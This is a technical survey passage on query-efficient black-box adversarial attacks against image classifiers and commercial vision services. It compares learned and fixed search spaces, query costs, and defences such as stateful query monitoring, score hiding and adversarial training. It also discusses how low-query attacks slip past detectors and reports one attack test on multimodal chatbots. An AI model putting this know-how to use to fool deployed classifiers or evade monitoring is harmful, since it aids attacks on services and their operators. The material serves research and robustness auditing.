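The attack by Krone and colleagues learns to predict the target's answers. It borrows from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions earn the most reward. For every image, it trains two small models from scratch, an actor and a critic. The actor stores an average and a spread for each value of the perturbation and draws new perturbations from them. The critic, a network with six hidden units, learns from past queries to predict the reward for any perturbation. After each query, the attack updates the critic 40 times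 and the actor 120 times. The actor trains on the critic's predictions, so these updates take no further queries.

Extra training saved surprisingly few queries. On CIFAR-10, raising the number of actor updates per query from 20 to 120 reduced the mean only from 120 queries to 107. How soon the actor settled on one pattern mattered more. The usual setting for this kind of learning lets the actor's random variation shrink much further, and the attack then needed 306 queries. Relying too heavily on early answers can therefore add more queries than better predictions save. The feedback in ZOO's sampling rule carries a similar risk.

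On ImageNet, the attack searches a 32 × 32 × 3 perturbation, the same size as ZOO's smallest space. It needed more queries on average than Square Attack, with 239 compared with 221 on Inception-v3 and 311 compared with 204 on ViT-B/16. On the hardest 5% of images for Inception-v3, however, it needed fewer, with a mean of 2,069 compared with 2,779. That makes sense, because an attack that succeeds within a few dozen queries has little time to learn. Krone and colleagues ran their ablations only on CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet results don't isolate the effect of learning.

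### Principal components of surrogate gradients

An attacker can also learn directions before sending any queries, by studying networks whose gradients are available. Li, Xu and colleagues compared a space of this kind with two fixed spaces of the same size. Their decision-based attack, QEBA, is a version of HopSkipJump, which estimates gradients from labels in the same way but draws its random directions from the full image, with 150,528 dimensions. QEBA draws them from one of three spaces with 9,408:

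- **Resizing:** random 56 × 56 perturbations in three colour channels, enlarged with bilinear interpolation.
- **Cosine waves:** the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction.
- **Principal components:** the leading components of other networks' gradients.

For the third space, Li, Xu and colleagues averaged the gradients of five public networks on each of 280,000 ImageNet photographs. They describe them as part of the validation set, but that set has only 50,000 images, so most must have come from elsewhere. If those came from the training set, the learned space was unusually closely related to the target, a ResNet-18 trained on that same set.

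The table shows the percentage of 50 targeted attacks that reached a given distortion. The L2 values are converted from the published mean squared errors.

| Search space | L2 below 12.3, 5,000 queries | L2 below 12.3, 10,000 queries | L2 below 3.9, 10,000 queries | L2 below 3.9, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 16% | 50% | 6% | 28% |
| Resizing | 40% | 74% | 32% | 70% |
| Cosine waves | 42% | 76% | 30% | 66% |
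| Principal components | 36% | 74% | 20% | 68% |

All three smaller spaces did far better than the full image, but the learned space had no advantage over the fixed ones. With only 50 image pairs, the differences between the three could be due to chance.

Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that 280,000 gradients may be too few to find the best components in such a large space. The components may also be mostly smooth patterns, because principal component analysis tends to produce patterns close to cosine waves when neighbouring values are correlated in much the same way across the whole image. In that case, the attacker could have used cosine waves to get much the same space without collecting any gradients.

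TREMBA, an attack that Zhichao Huang and Tong Zhang introduced in 2019, trains an encoder and a decoder to produce perturbations that fool the surrogate. It then uses NES to search the encoder's compressed codes while querying the target. The search therefore starts among perturbations that already fool the surrogate, whereas QEBA's components only describe where gradients tend to lie. This should help most when the target resembles the surrogate.

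### An autoencoder trained on gradients

The low-rank attack by Liu and colleagues trains its autoencoder on gradients instead. It has four steps:

1. Compute the gradients of a surrogate, DenseNet-121, on 9,000 photographs.
2. Multiply each gradient by an attribution map, which estimates how much each part of the photograph contributed to the classification.
3. Train an autoencoder to reconstruct both the original and the weighted gradients.
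4. Draw random codes, decode them into full-size directions, and use these in place of an existing attack's random directions.

Liu and colleagues added learned directions to three decision-based attacks: HopSkipJump, Sign-Opt and RamBoAttack. The table gives the median L2 distortion of each original attack and of its modified version, which uses the attribution method Grad-CAM. The attacks are untargeted except where noted.

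| Attack | ImageNet, vision transformer | ImageNet, EfficientNet | Bird species, ResNet-50 | Car models, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1.63 → 1.07 | 2.05 → 1.40 | 2.64 → 0.82 | 2.94 → 2.51 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 4.14 → 2.78 | 6.50 → 5.84 | 9.14 → 3.64 | 9.62 → 6.63 |
| Sign-Opt | 5.57 → 1.71 | 5.32 → 2.46 | 3.05 → 0.55 | 3.09 → 2.23 |
| RamBoAttack | 1.88 → 1.10 | 2.05 → 1.32 | 2.53 → 1.04 | 2.73 → 1.79 |

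The distortion fell in every case, by 10% to 82%. Learned directions can also save many queries. On the bird classifier, HopSkipJump needed about 10,000 queries to fool a third of the images with a distortion of at most 2, while the version with learned directions needed fewer than 1,000.

These results don't show how much of the gain came from learning. The original HopSkipJump searches the full image, and QEBA had already improved it greatly with fixed spaces that need no surrogate. Liu and colleagues did not run HopSkipJump in a fixed low-frequency space, so some of the drop from 1.63 to 1.07 may come from using smoother directions.

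Their test with the score-based bandit attack comes closer to the missing comparison, because they used the version with tiling, which already searches a coarse space. On ImageNet, the learned directions reduced the median distortion from 10.55 to 4.00 with up to 10,000 queries. On the bird classifier, it fell from 11.18 to 2.73. But the baseline looks suspiciously weak, because a median of 10.55 means the tiled attack failed to get below 5 on at least half of the images. It stayed within that limit on 84.5% of images in the original experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, and on 56% to 79% in the PPBA comparison, with only 2,000 queries. The networks differ, but the gap is large enough that the attack's settings may be partly responsible.

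Liu and colleagues found no real improvement from using principal components instead of the full image, whereas QEBA's components had clearly helped. The difference may be due to the amount of data, since QEBA used 31 times as many photographs. Liu and colleagues kept 9,024 components, but their 9,000 gradients can have at most 9,000. Unless they treated the colour channels separately, their space therefore contained every gradient in the sample, including patterns specific to single photographs. The autoencoder's advantage over this version of principal component analysis is thus weak evidence that a learned space has to be nonlinear.

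### How close the surrogate's data are to the target's

For the attacks on ImageNet networks in the table, the 9,000 photographs came from ImageNet's validation set. Liu and colleagues excluded the attacked images, but the photographs show the same 1,000 classes that the targets had learned, and the same people collected them in the same way as the training images. Few people attacking a private model would have data this similar to its training data.

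Liu and colleagues tested a more distant source, Caltech-101, which contains photographs of everyday objects in 101 categories. On the vision transformer, HopSkipJump's median distortion was 1.31 to 1.35 with Caltech-101, depending on the attribution method, compared with 1.07 to 1.12 with ImageNet photographs. Switching to Caltech-101 therefore lost nearly half of the improvement over 1.63. On EfficientNet, the switch made almost no difference. Even this test may not fully separate the surrogate from the target, because the standard public version of DenseNet-121 was trained on ImageNet.

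The bird classifier gives a wider range of comparisons. For a ResNet-50 trained only on birds, the median distortion was 1.81 with the original HopSkipJump and fell as follows with directions learned from different photographs:

| Photographs used to learn the directions | Median L2 distortion |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.58 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.64 |
| Faces | 0.75 |
| Cars | 0.79 |

More closely related data reduced the distortion further, but even photographs of faces cut it by more than half. A thousand ImageNet photographs were enough to bring it down to 0.72. Photographs of faces contain no information about how to tell bird species apart, so most of the benefit must come from patterns that gradients share across many kinds of images. Smoothness is probably one of these patterns, and a fixed low-frequency space provides it without any training data.

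### Using saliency to choose where to search

Attribution maps show which parts of a photograph are important more directly than ZOO's record of past changes does, at least for the surrogate model. Liu and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained with the maps gave better attacks than one trained on gradients alone. The four attribution methods they tried produced nearly identical results, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on locating the important areas very precisely.

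This is a controlled test of saliency but not of ZOO's rule, because the saliency maps affect which directions the autoencoder learns, and the attack then draws its codes at random without giving some regions more queries than others.

An attack restricted to the main object can perform poorly. A 2023 attack by Esmaeili and colleagues separates the foreground from the background and changes only the foreground. When Liu and colleagues ran it on EfficientNet, its median distortion was 16.33, compared with 1.30 to 1.49 for HopSkipJump with learned directions. They suggest that it may do reasonably well with very few queries but then stops improving. The two attacks differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of excluding the background. Still, it is a reason to sample less important regions less often rather than exclude them completely.

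### Searching the codes of an image autoencoder

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use an autoencoder trained to reconstruct photographs, as one version of AutoZOOM does. Their attack, LGC, changes the photograph's code from z₀ to z, decodes both, and adds only the difference to the original image:

x = x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀)

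where G is the decoder. The subtraction removes most of the blur that the autoencoder would otherwise introduce.

LGC uses the search method of CGBA, a decision-based attack that looks for the boundary along a semicircle. In this study, CGBA searched a fixed space of low-frequency cosine waves, so comparing the two is nearly a test of a learned space against a fixed one. The table gives median L2 distortions for untargeted attacks on 200 ImageNet photographs per network.

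| Network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | CGBA, fixed space | 10.1 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Vision transformer | LGC, learned space | 8.9 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| VGG-16 | CGBA, fixed space | 9.0 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| VGG-16 | LGC, learned space | 9.1 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | CGBA, fixed space | 19.9 | 14.9 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
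| ResNet-50 | LGC, learned space | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

On the vision transformer and VGG-16, the two attacks were about equal up to 2,500 queries. After that, the attack in the fixed space did better, and LGC ended with about twice its distortion. The autoencoder's codes probably can't represent some of the detail that very small perturbations need. An attacker could avoid this limit by starting with the codes and moving to a larger space later, much as ZOO does with its grids, but Khine and colleagues did not try that.

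CGBA seems to have worked poorly on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, since on both it did worse than the older HopSkipJump, which searched the full image. LGC's lead over HopSkipJump on ResNet-50, with a median of 1.8 against 3.4, is therefore a more realistic measure of its advantage than its large lead over CGBA.

LGC also had less distortion than CGBA in the targeted attacks, with a median of 5.6 against CGBA's 8.3 on the vision transformer after 10,000 queries. But if the first code doesn't produce the target class, Khine and colleagues correct it with up to 50 steps of ADAM on a classification loss. They don't name the network that supplies the gradients. If it is the network under attack, this step requires white-box access.

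### What the savings cost

Learned spaces bring back some of the dependence on other models that Chen and colleagues designed ZOO to avoid, though they depend on them less than the older surrogate attacks did. Perturbations made on the surrogate don't have to work on the target, because the target's outputs still guide every step. A poor surrogate therefore usually wastes queries rather than making the attack fail. The attack can fail, however, if the space excludes the small perturbations the attacker wants, as LGC's seems to do on the vision transformer.

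Query counts leave out the computation and storage needed to build the search space. QEBA's principal components required 1.4 million gradients from five networks. Even after averaging, the gradients take up about 170 gigabytes at four bytes per value, and the finished components take up another 5.7 gigabytes. The attacker builds the space only once and can then use it to attack any number of images. Google charged $1.50 per thousand queries when Li, Ji and colleagues tested its service, so saving 9,000 queries, as in the bird example, would save $13.50 per image. Krone and colleagues' attack needs no surrogate, but it must train its actor and critic again for every image, with 160 updates per query.

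Dependence on other models matters more to someone auditing a specialized classifier, who may have no similar network or data to learn from. Fixed low-frequency spaces avoid this problem and are still competitive. Reza and colleagues used one in their score-based attack, with no surrogate or learned directions. On ResNet-50, with an L2 limit of 1 and 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 76.8% of images in untargeted attacks, compared with 58.1% for Square Attack. In targeted attacks with a limit of 4, the figures were 71.6% and 35.5%. A fixed low-frequency space is therefore a better baseline for new learned spaces than the full image, the baseline in most of the low-rank attack's results.

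## Tests on deployed services and defended models

In the most recent tests on commercial image-labelling services, an attack that uses only the top label succeeded on most photographs with about 20 queries. The reductions in queries measured in the laboratory therefore seem to carry over to these services, although "success" is easier there than on an ImageNet network. They carry over much less well to networks trained to resist attacks. Within 1,000 queries, Square Attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 79% of images, but one trained on adversarial examples on only 16%.

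### Google Cloud Vision in 2018 and 2019

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues altered a photograph of skiers so that Google Cloud Vision, a service that returns a list of labels for an image, labeled it "dog". "Dog" came first with a score of 91% and "skiing" disappeared, but "snow" and "winter" remained. They changed no pixel value by more than 0.1, twice the limit in their Inception-v3 tests. They published this result for one image, without a query count.

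Ilyas and colleagues could not use their full-probability attack on the service because its answers were incomplete. The list of labels varied in length and did not include "dog" for the original photograph of skiers, so there was no "dog" score to raise. They instead started from a photograph of a dog and gradually changed it into the photograph of the skiers while keeping "dog" on the list. On Inception-v3, the attack needed a median of 49,624 queries with only the top class and its score available, compared with 11,550 with all the probabilities, and the success rate fell from 99.2% to 93.6%.

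Guo and colleagues attacked the same service with their low-frequency boundary attack, using only the top label. For a photograph of a dog, the attack changed that label from "dog breed" to "close-up". The change to the image was fairly unobtrusive after about 1,000 queries, whereas the ordinary boundary attack had not found a small enough change after 8,000. This agrees with their laboratory results, but it too comes from a single image.

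The new label also shows how hard it is to define a successful attack on such a service. An ImageNet network picks one of 1,000 classes, so a new top class is usually an error. A labelling service returns overlapping descriptions, and "close-up" may well be true of a dog photograph, so the attack removed the best label from first place without necessarily producing a wrong one.

Both results are now seven or eight years old, and Google may have replaced the model since.

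### Commercial services since then

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two untargeted, label-only attacks on four services, using ImageNet photographs and changing each pixel value by at most 0.05. Both attacks work from coarse to fine, flipping the sign of the perturbation over large groups of pixels before smaller ones. The older attack, ADBA, starts with the same change everywhere, while the new one, DPAttack, starts with a pattern based on the photograph's frequencies.

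| Service | ADBA, success rate | ADBA, median queries | DPAttack, success rate | DPAttack, median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 61 | 100% | 23 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 26 | 100% | 21 |
| Tencent | 33% | 25 | 75% | 23 |
| Baidu | 65% | 25 | 90% | 21 |

The services look easier to fool than a ResNet-50 from 2015, on which DPAttack succeeded on only 55% of images within 50 queries. Commercial models are unlikely to be that much weaker. The more likely reason is that their labels overlap, so a switch from one reasonable description to another can count as a success. The table therefore shows DPAttack's efficiency advantage over ADBA more reliably than it shows how often a service makes real mistakes.

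Other recent tests are harder to interpret. *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports a 92% success rate on 50 images sent to Baidu's service, but the attack started from perturbations made with white-box access to another model. Many images fooled the service before the queries were finished, so much of the success came from those starting perturbations. In *GreedyPixel* (2025), an attack with at most 400 queries lowered the correct class's score on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon's Rekognition, sometimes to zero. It changed fewer than 50 pixels per image, with no limit on the size of each change, which shows that attackers can find sparse perturbations as well as smooth ones with few queries. The paper gives examples but no success rate.

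Some reports cover only one image. *STBA* (2024) tested three services with an adversarial image made on a ResNet-152. Baidu's top label changed from "building" to "street", but "street" was already among its labels for the original photograph. *PuriDefense* (2024) describes a boundary attack on Google's service, limited to 2,500 queries, that changed one image almost imperceptibly.

A single success refutes a claim that a service is immune, but it is weak evidence of how often an attack works. If the researchers picked the image at random, one success rules out only success rates below 5%, at the 95% confidence level. If they picked it because the attack worked, it doesn't rule out even those rates. With 46 successes on 50 random images, the plausible range narrows to about 81% to 97%. A handful of images also can't establish a typical query count or show whether a service has become safer,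 because the operator can change the model between tests.

The reduction in queries may not carry over to chatbots that accept images. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports a test of AttackVLM, a query-guided attack, with 121 queries per image. It succeeded on 1% of images against GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and on none against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Doubling the number of queries raised the rate for GPT-5 to 2% and left the others unchanged. These models answer in free text, so the attacker gets neither a score nor a label from a fixed list. However, the paper proposes a rival attack, and a better-tuned version of AttackVLM might do better.

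### What a query count means to an operator

The number of queries determines how much an attack costs, how long it takes and how many traces it leaves. The table converts some query counts to dollars and time, using Google's former price of $1.50 per thousand queries and an assumed limit of one query per second.

| Attack | Queries per image | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, untargeted, full run on Inception-v3 | 384,000 | $576 | 4.4 days |
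| NES, targeted, Inception-v3 | 11,550 | $17 | 3.2 hours |
| Low-frequency boundary attack, Google Cloud Vision | 1,000 | $1.50 | 17 minutes |
| DPAttack, Google Cloud Vision | About 20 | 3 cents | 20 seconds |

The attacks have different goals and size limits, so the table doesn't rank them. It does show that prices and rate limits that would stop most people from using ZOO are no obstacle to the newest attacks. Attacking 10,000 images at about 20 queries each would cost $300.

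Prices per query have changed much less than query counts. According to *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, 121 queries cost about $0.15 on GPT-5 and $0.21 on each of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, or $1.27 to $1.76 per thousand queries.

### Monitoring sequences of queries

An attack sends many versions of the same picture, which few ordinary customers do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that operators keep a history of queries and look for such sequences instead of judging each image separately. In the usual design, as described in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), the system reduces each image to a short description, compares it with those of earlier queries, and raises an alarm when the similarity passes a threshold. The operator can then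 refuse to answer or close the account, and the attacker has to start again.

The 2019 system used a neural network to compute the descriptions. According to *Blacklight* (2020), the network was so difficult to train that the method had only worked on small images such as those in CIFAR-10. *Blacklight* also criticizes the system for clearing its history after each detection to save computation. As a result, it caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, and a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue. Blacklight replaces the network with hash fingerprints, short codes that a computer can compare quickly. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off*, defences of this type have reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

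That figure is a best case, and the threshold involves a trade-off with false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of security camera stills, which are nearly identical even when there is no attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) makes the same objection to comparing queries one pair at a time, and adds that this method is less reliable against attackers who adapt to it.

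Another method, boundary detection, looks for a run of queries in which the two most likely classes have almost equal probabilities, regardless of how similar the images are. It does this because attacks tend to end near the boundary between classes. ZOO should be easy to detect because, after its first success, it reduces the distortion while the two leading classes stay almost equally likely.

Attacks that use fewer queries are harder to detect because they leave less evidence. ZOO sends hundreds of thousands of near-copies, which are unmistakable, but a customer who crops and resubmits a photograph might also send a dozen similar images. A threshold low enough to catch a 20-query attack early will probably flag more of these customers.

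### Hiding or disturbing the answers

An operator can also make each answer less useful by returning only the top label. This used to greatly increase the number of queries an attacker needed, by more than 200-fold in the targeted tests by Ilyas and colleagues. For untargeted attacks, the gap is now small. On ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.05, DPAttack needed a mean of 180 queries and a median of 39 using labels alone, while Square Attack, which uses scores, needed 73 and 11. Both succeeded on all their test images, so hiding the scores seems to multiply the number of queries by about three, although the two attacks were tested on different images. Hiding the scores may still protect better against targeted attacks, since Liu, Zhang and colleagues expect their starting pattern to be less useful for reaching a specific class.

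Rounding the scores affects some attacks much more than others. A finite difference compares two almost identical images, and rounding usually gives both the same score, so the estimated slope is zero. Attacks that make large changes to the image cause larger differences in the score, which are more likely to remain after rounding.

Random noise is even more damaging to finite differences. If a service's noise shifts ZOO's loss by about 0.001 at random, dividing the difference between two such values by 0.0002 gives an error of about 7 in the slope, compared with roughly 0.005 from single-precision rounding. Averaging repeated queries reduces the error slowly, because halving it takes four times as many queries. A larger nudge is more effective, but it measures the slope less locally.

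Noise can also make a small attack space more useful. If the number of steps grows with the square of the number of variables, as in Duchi and colleagues' worst case, making the space 87 times smaller could reduce the number of steps by far more than a factor of 87.

Defenders have tried adding randomness at several points. *PuriDefense* proposes a randomized clean-up of the image before classification. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) summarizes other work in which randomizing a network's internal features protected it better than randomizing its input, with little loss of accuracy. It also describes a defence that alters the scores to mislead score-based attacks but leaves the classifications intact. None of these measures makes the network more robust, so they offer little protection against adversarial images made using another model.

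### Filters and adversarial training

Some defences filter the image before it reaches the network, for example by compressing it or reducing the number of brightness levels. These filters remove fine detail, including many adversarial perturbations, but low-frequency perturbations largely survive. Guo and colleagues found that searching for low-frequency perturbations weakened such defences considerably, even though the attack used no knowledge of the filter. The ordinary boundary attack had made no progress against the same filters. A filter that looks effective against an attack on the full image may therefore protect much less against an attack in a coarse space.

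Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly, has held up better. Djilani and colleagues attacked ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 5,000 images, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 (about 0.016) and a limit of 1,000 queries for Square Attack. The last column gives the success rate of AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly white-box attacks.

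| Network | Training | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 79.0% | – |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 20.6% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 16.1% | 43.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Adversarial | 15.1% | 42.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial, with extensive data augmentation | 8.6% | 26.0% |
| Swin-L | Adversarial, with extensive data augmentation | 8.7% | 26.0% |

Adversarial training cut Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-50 by a factor of five, and the rate was half that on the strongest networks. But these networks are still far from safe. Square Attack found only about a third to two fifths as many vulnerable images as AutoAttack, so an auditor who relied on 1,000 Square Attack queries would greatly overestimate the networks' robustness.

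Search directions learned from ordinary networks were of little use against adversarially trained ones. TREMBA, which searches a space of perturbations learned from surrogates, succeeded on 89.6% of images for the ordinary ResNet-50 but only 3.6% for the adversarially trained one. Quadrupling the number of search steps raised its success rate on the adversarially trained network to only 5.2%. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 images and found a likely reason: the gradients of adversarially trained networks resembled one another more than they resembled those of ordinary networks. Surrogates can still help if they are adversarially trained too. BASES, an attack that adjusts the weights of a group of surrogates according to the target's outputs, succeeded on 1.3% of images for Swin-L with ordinary surrogates and 12.6% when the group included adversarially trained ones. The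 second rate was higher than Square Attack's.

The limit on perturbation size matters as much for defended models as it does for ordinary networks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attacked a WideResNet-50 adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 8/255, or about 0.031. At a limit of 0.03, ADBA succeeded on 26% of images and the better version of DPAttack on 28%. At 0.1, the figures were 85.5% and 87%. DPAttack had a large lead on commercial services but almost none on this model, so an attack's efficiency on undefended models is a poor guide to its performance on defended ones.

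### Exposing misleading gradients

Some defences defeat white-box attacks through gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker without making the network robust. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels, a tiny change to the image usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow, although a slightly larger change might easily fool the network.

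Query-based attacks can expose gradient masking because they need only the network's outputs. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so more information should never lead to a worse result. If a query-based attack succeeds more often than a gradient-based one under the same limit on perturbation size, the gradient-based attack must have failed for some reason other than the network's robustness. AutoAttack includes Square Attack as a safeguard against this. A developer who suspects masking should check the results of each component attack separately, because the combined success rate doesn't show which attack found the errors.

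ZOO is a poor choice for detecting this kind of masking. With eight brightness levels, it changes a pixel by less than a thousandth of the gap between levels, so nearly all its estimated slopes would be zero too. Square Attack changes many pixels at once by the maximum allowed amount, which pushes some of them to another level and changes the score. ZOO is more useful when the output varies smoothly but backpropagation can't compute a gradient through one of the defence's steps.

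Black-box tests can also reveal weaknesses that don't show up in a white-box ranking. Djilani and colleagues tested a defence that combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. It ranked second on a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, but several attacks that use surrogates fooled it more often than they fooled much older defended networks. The surrogates were also ordinary networks, so they probably resembled the undefended half of the combination.
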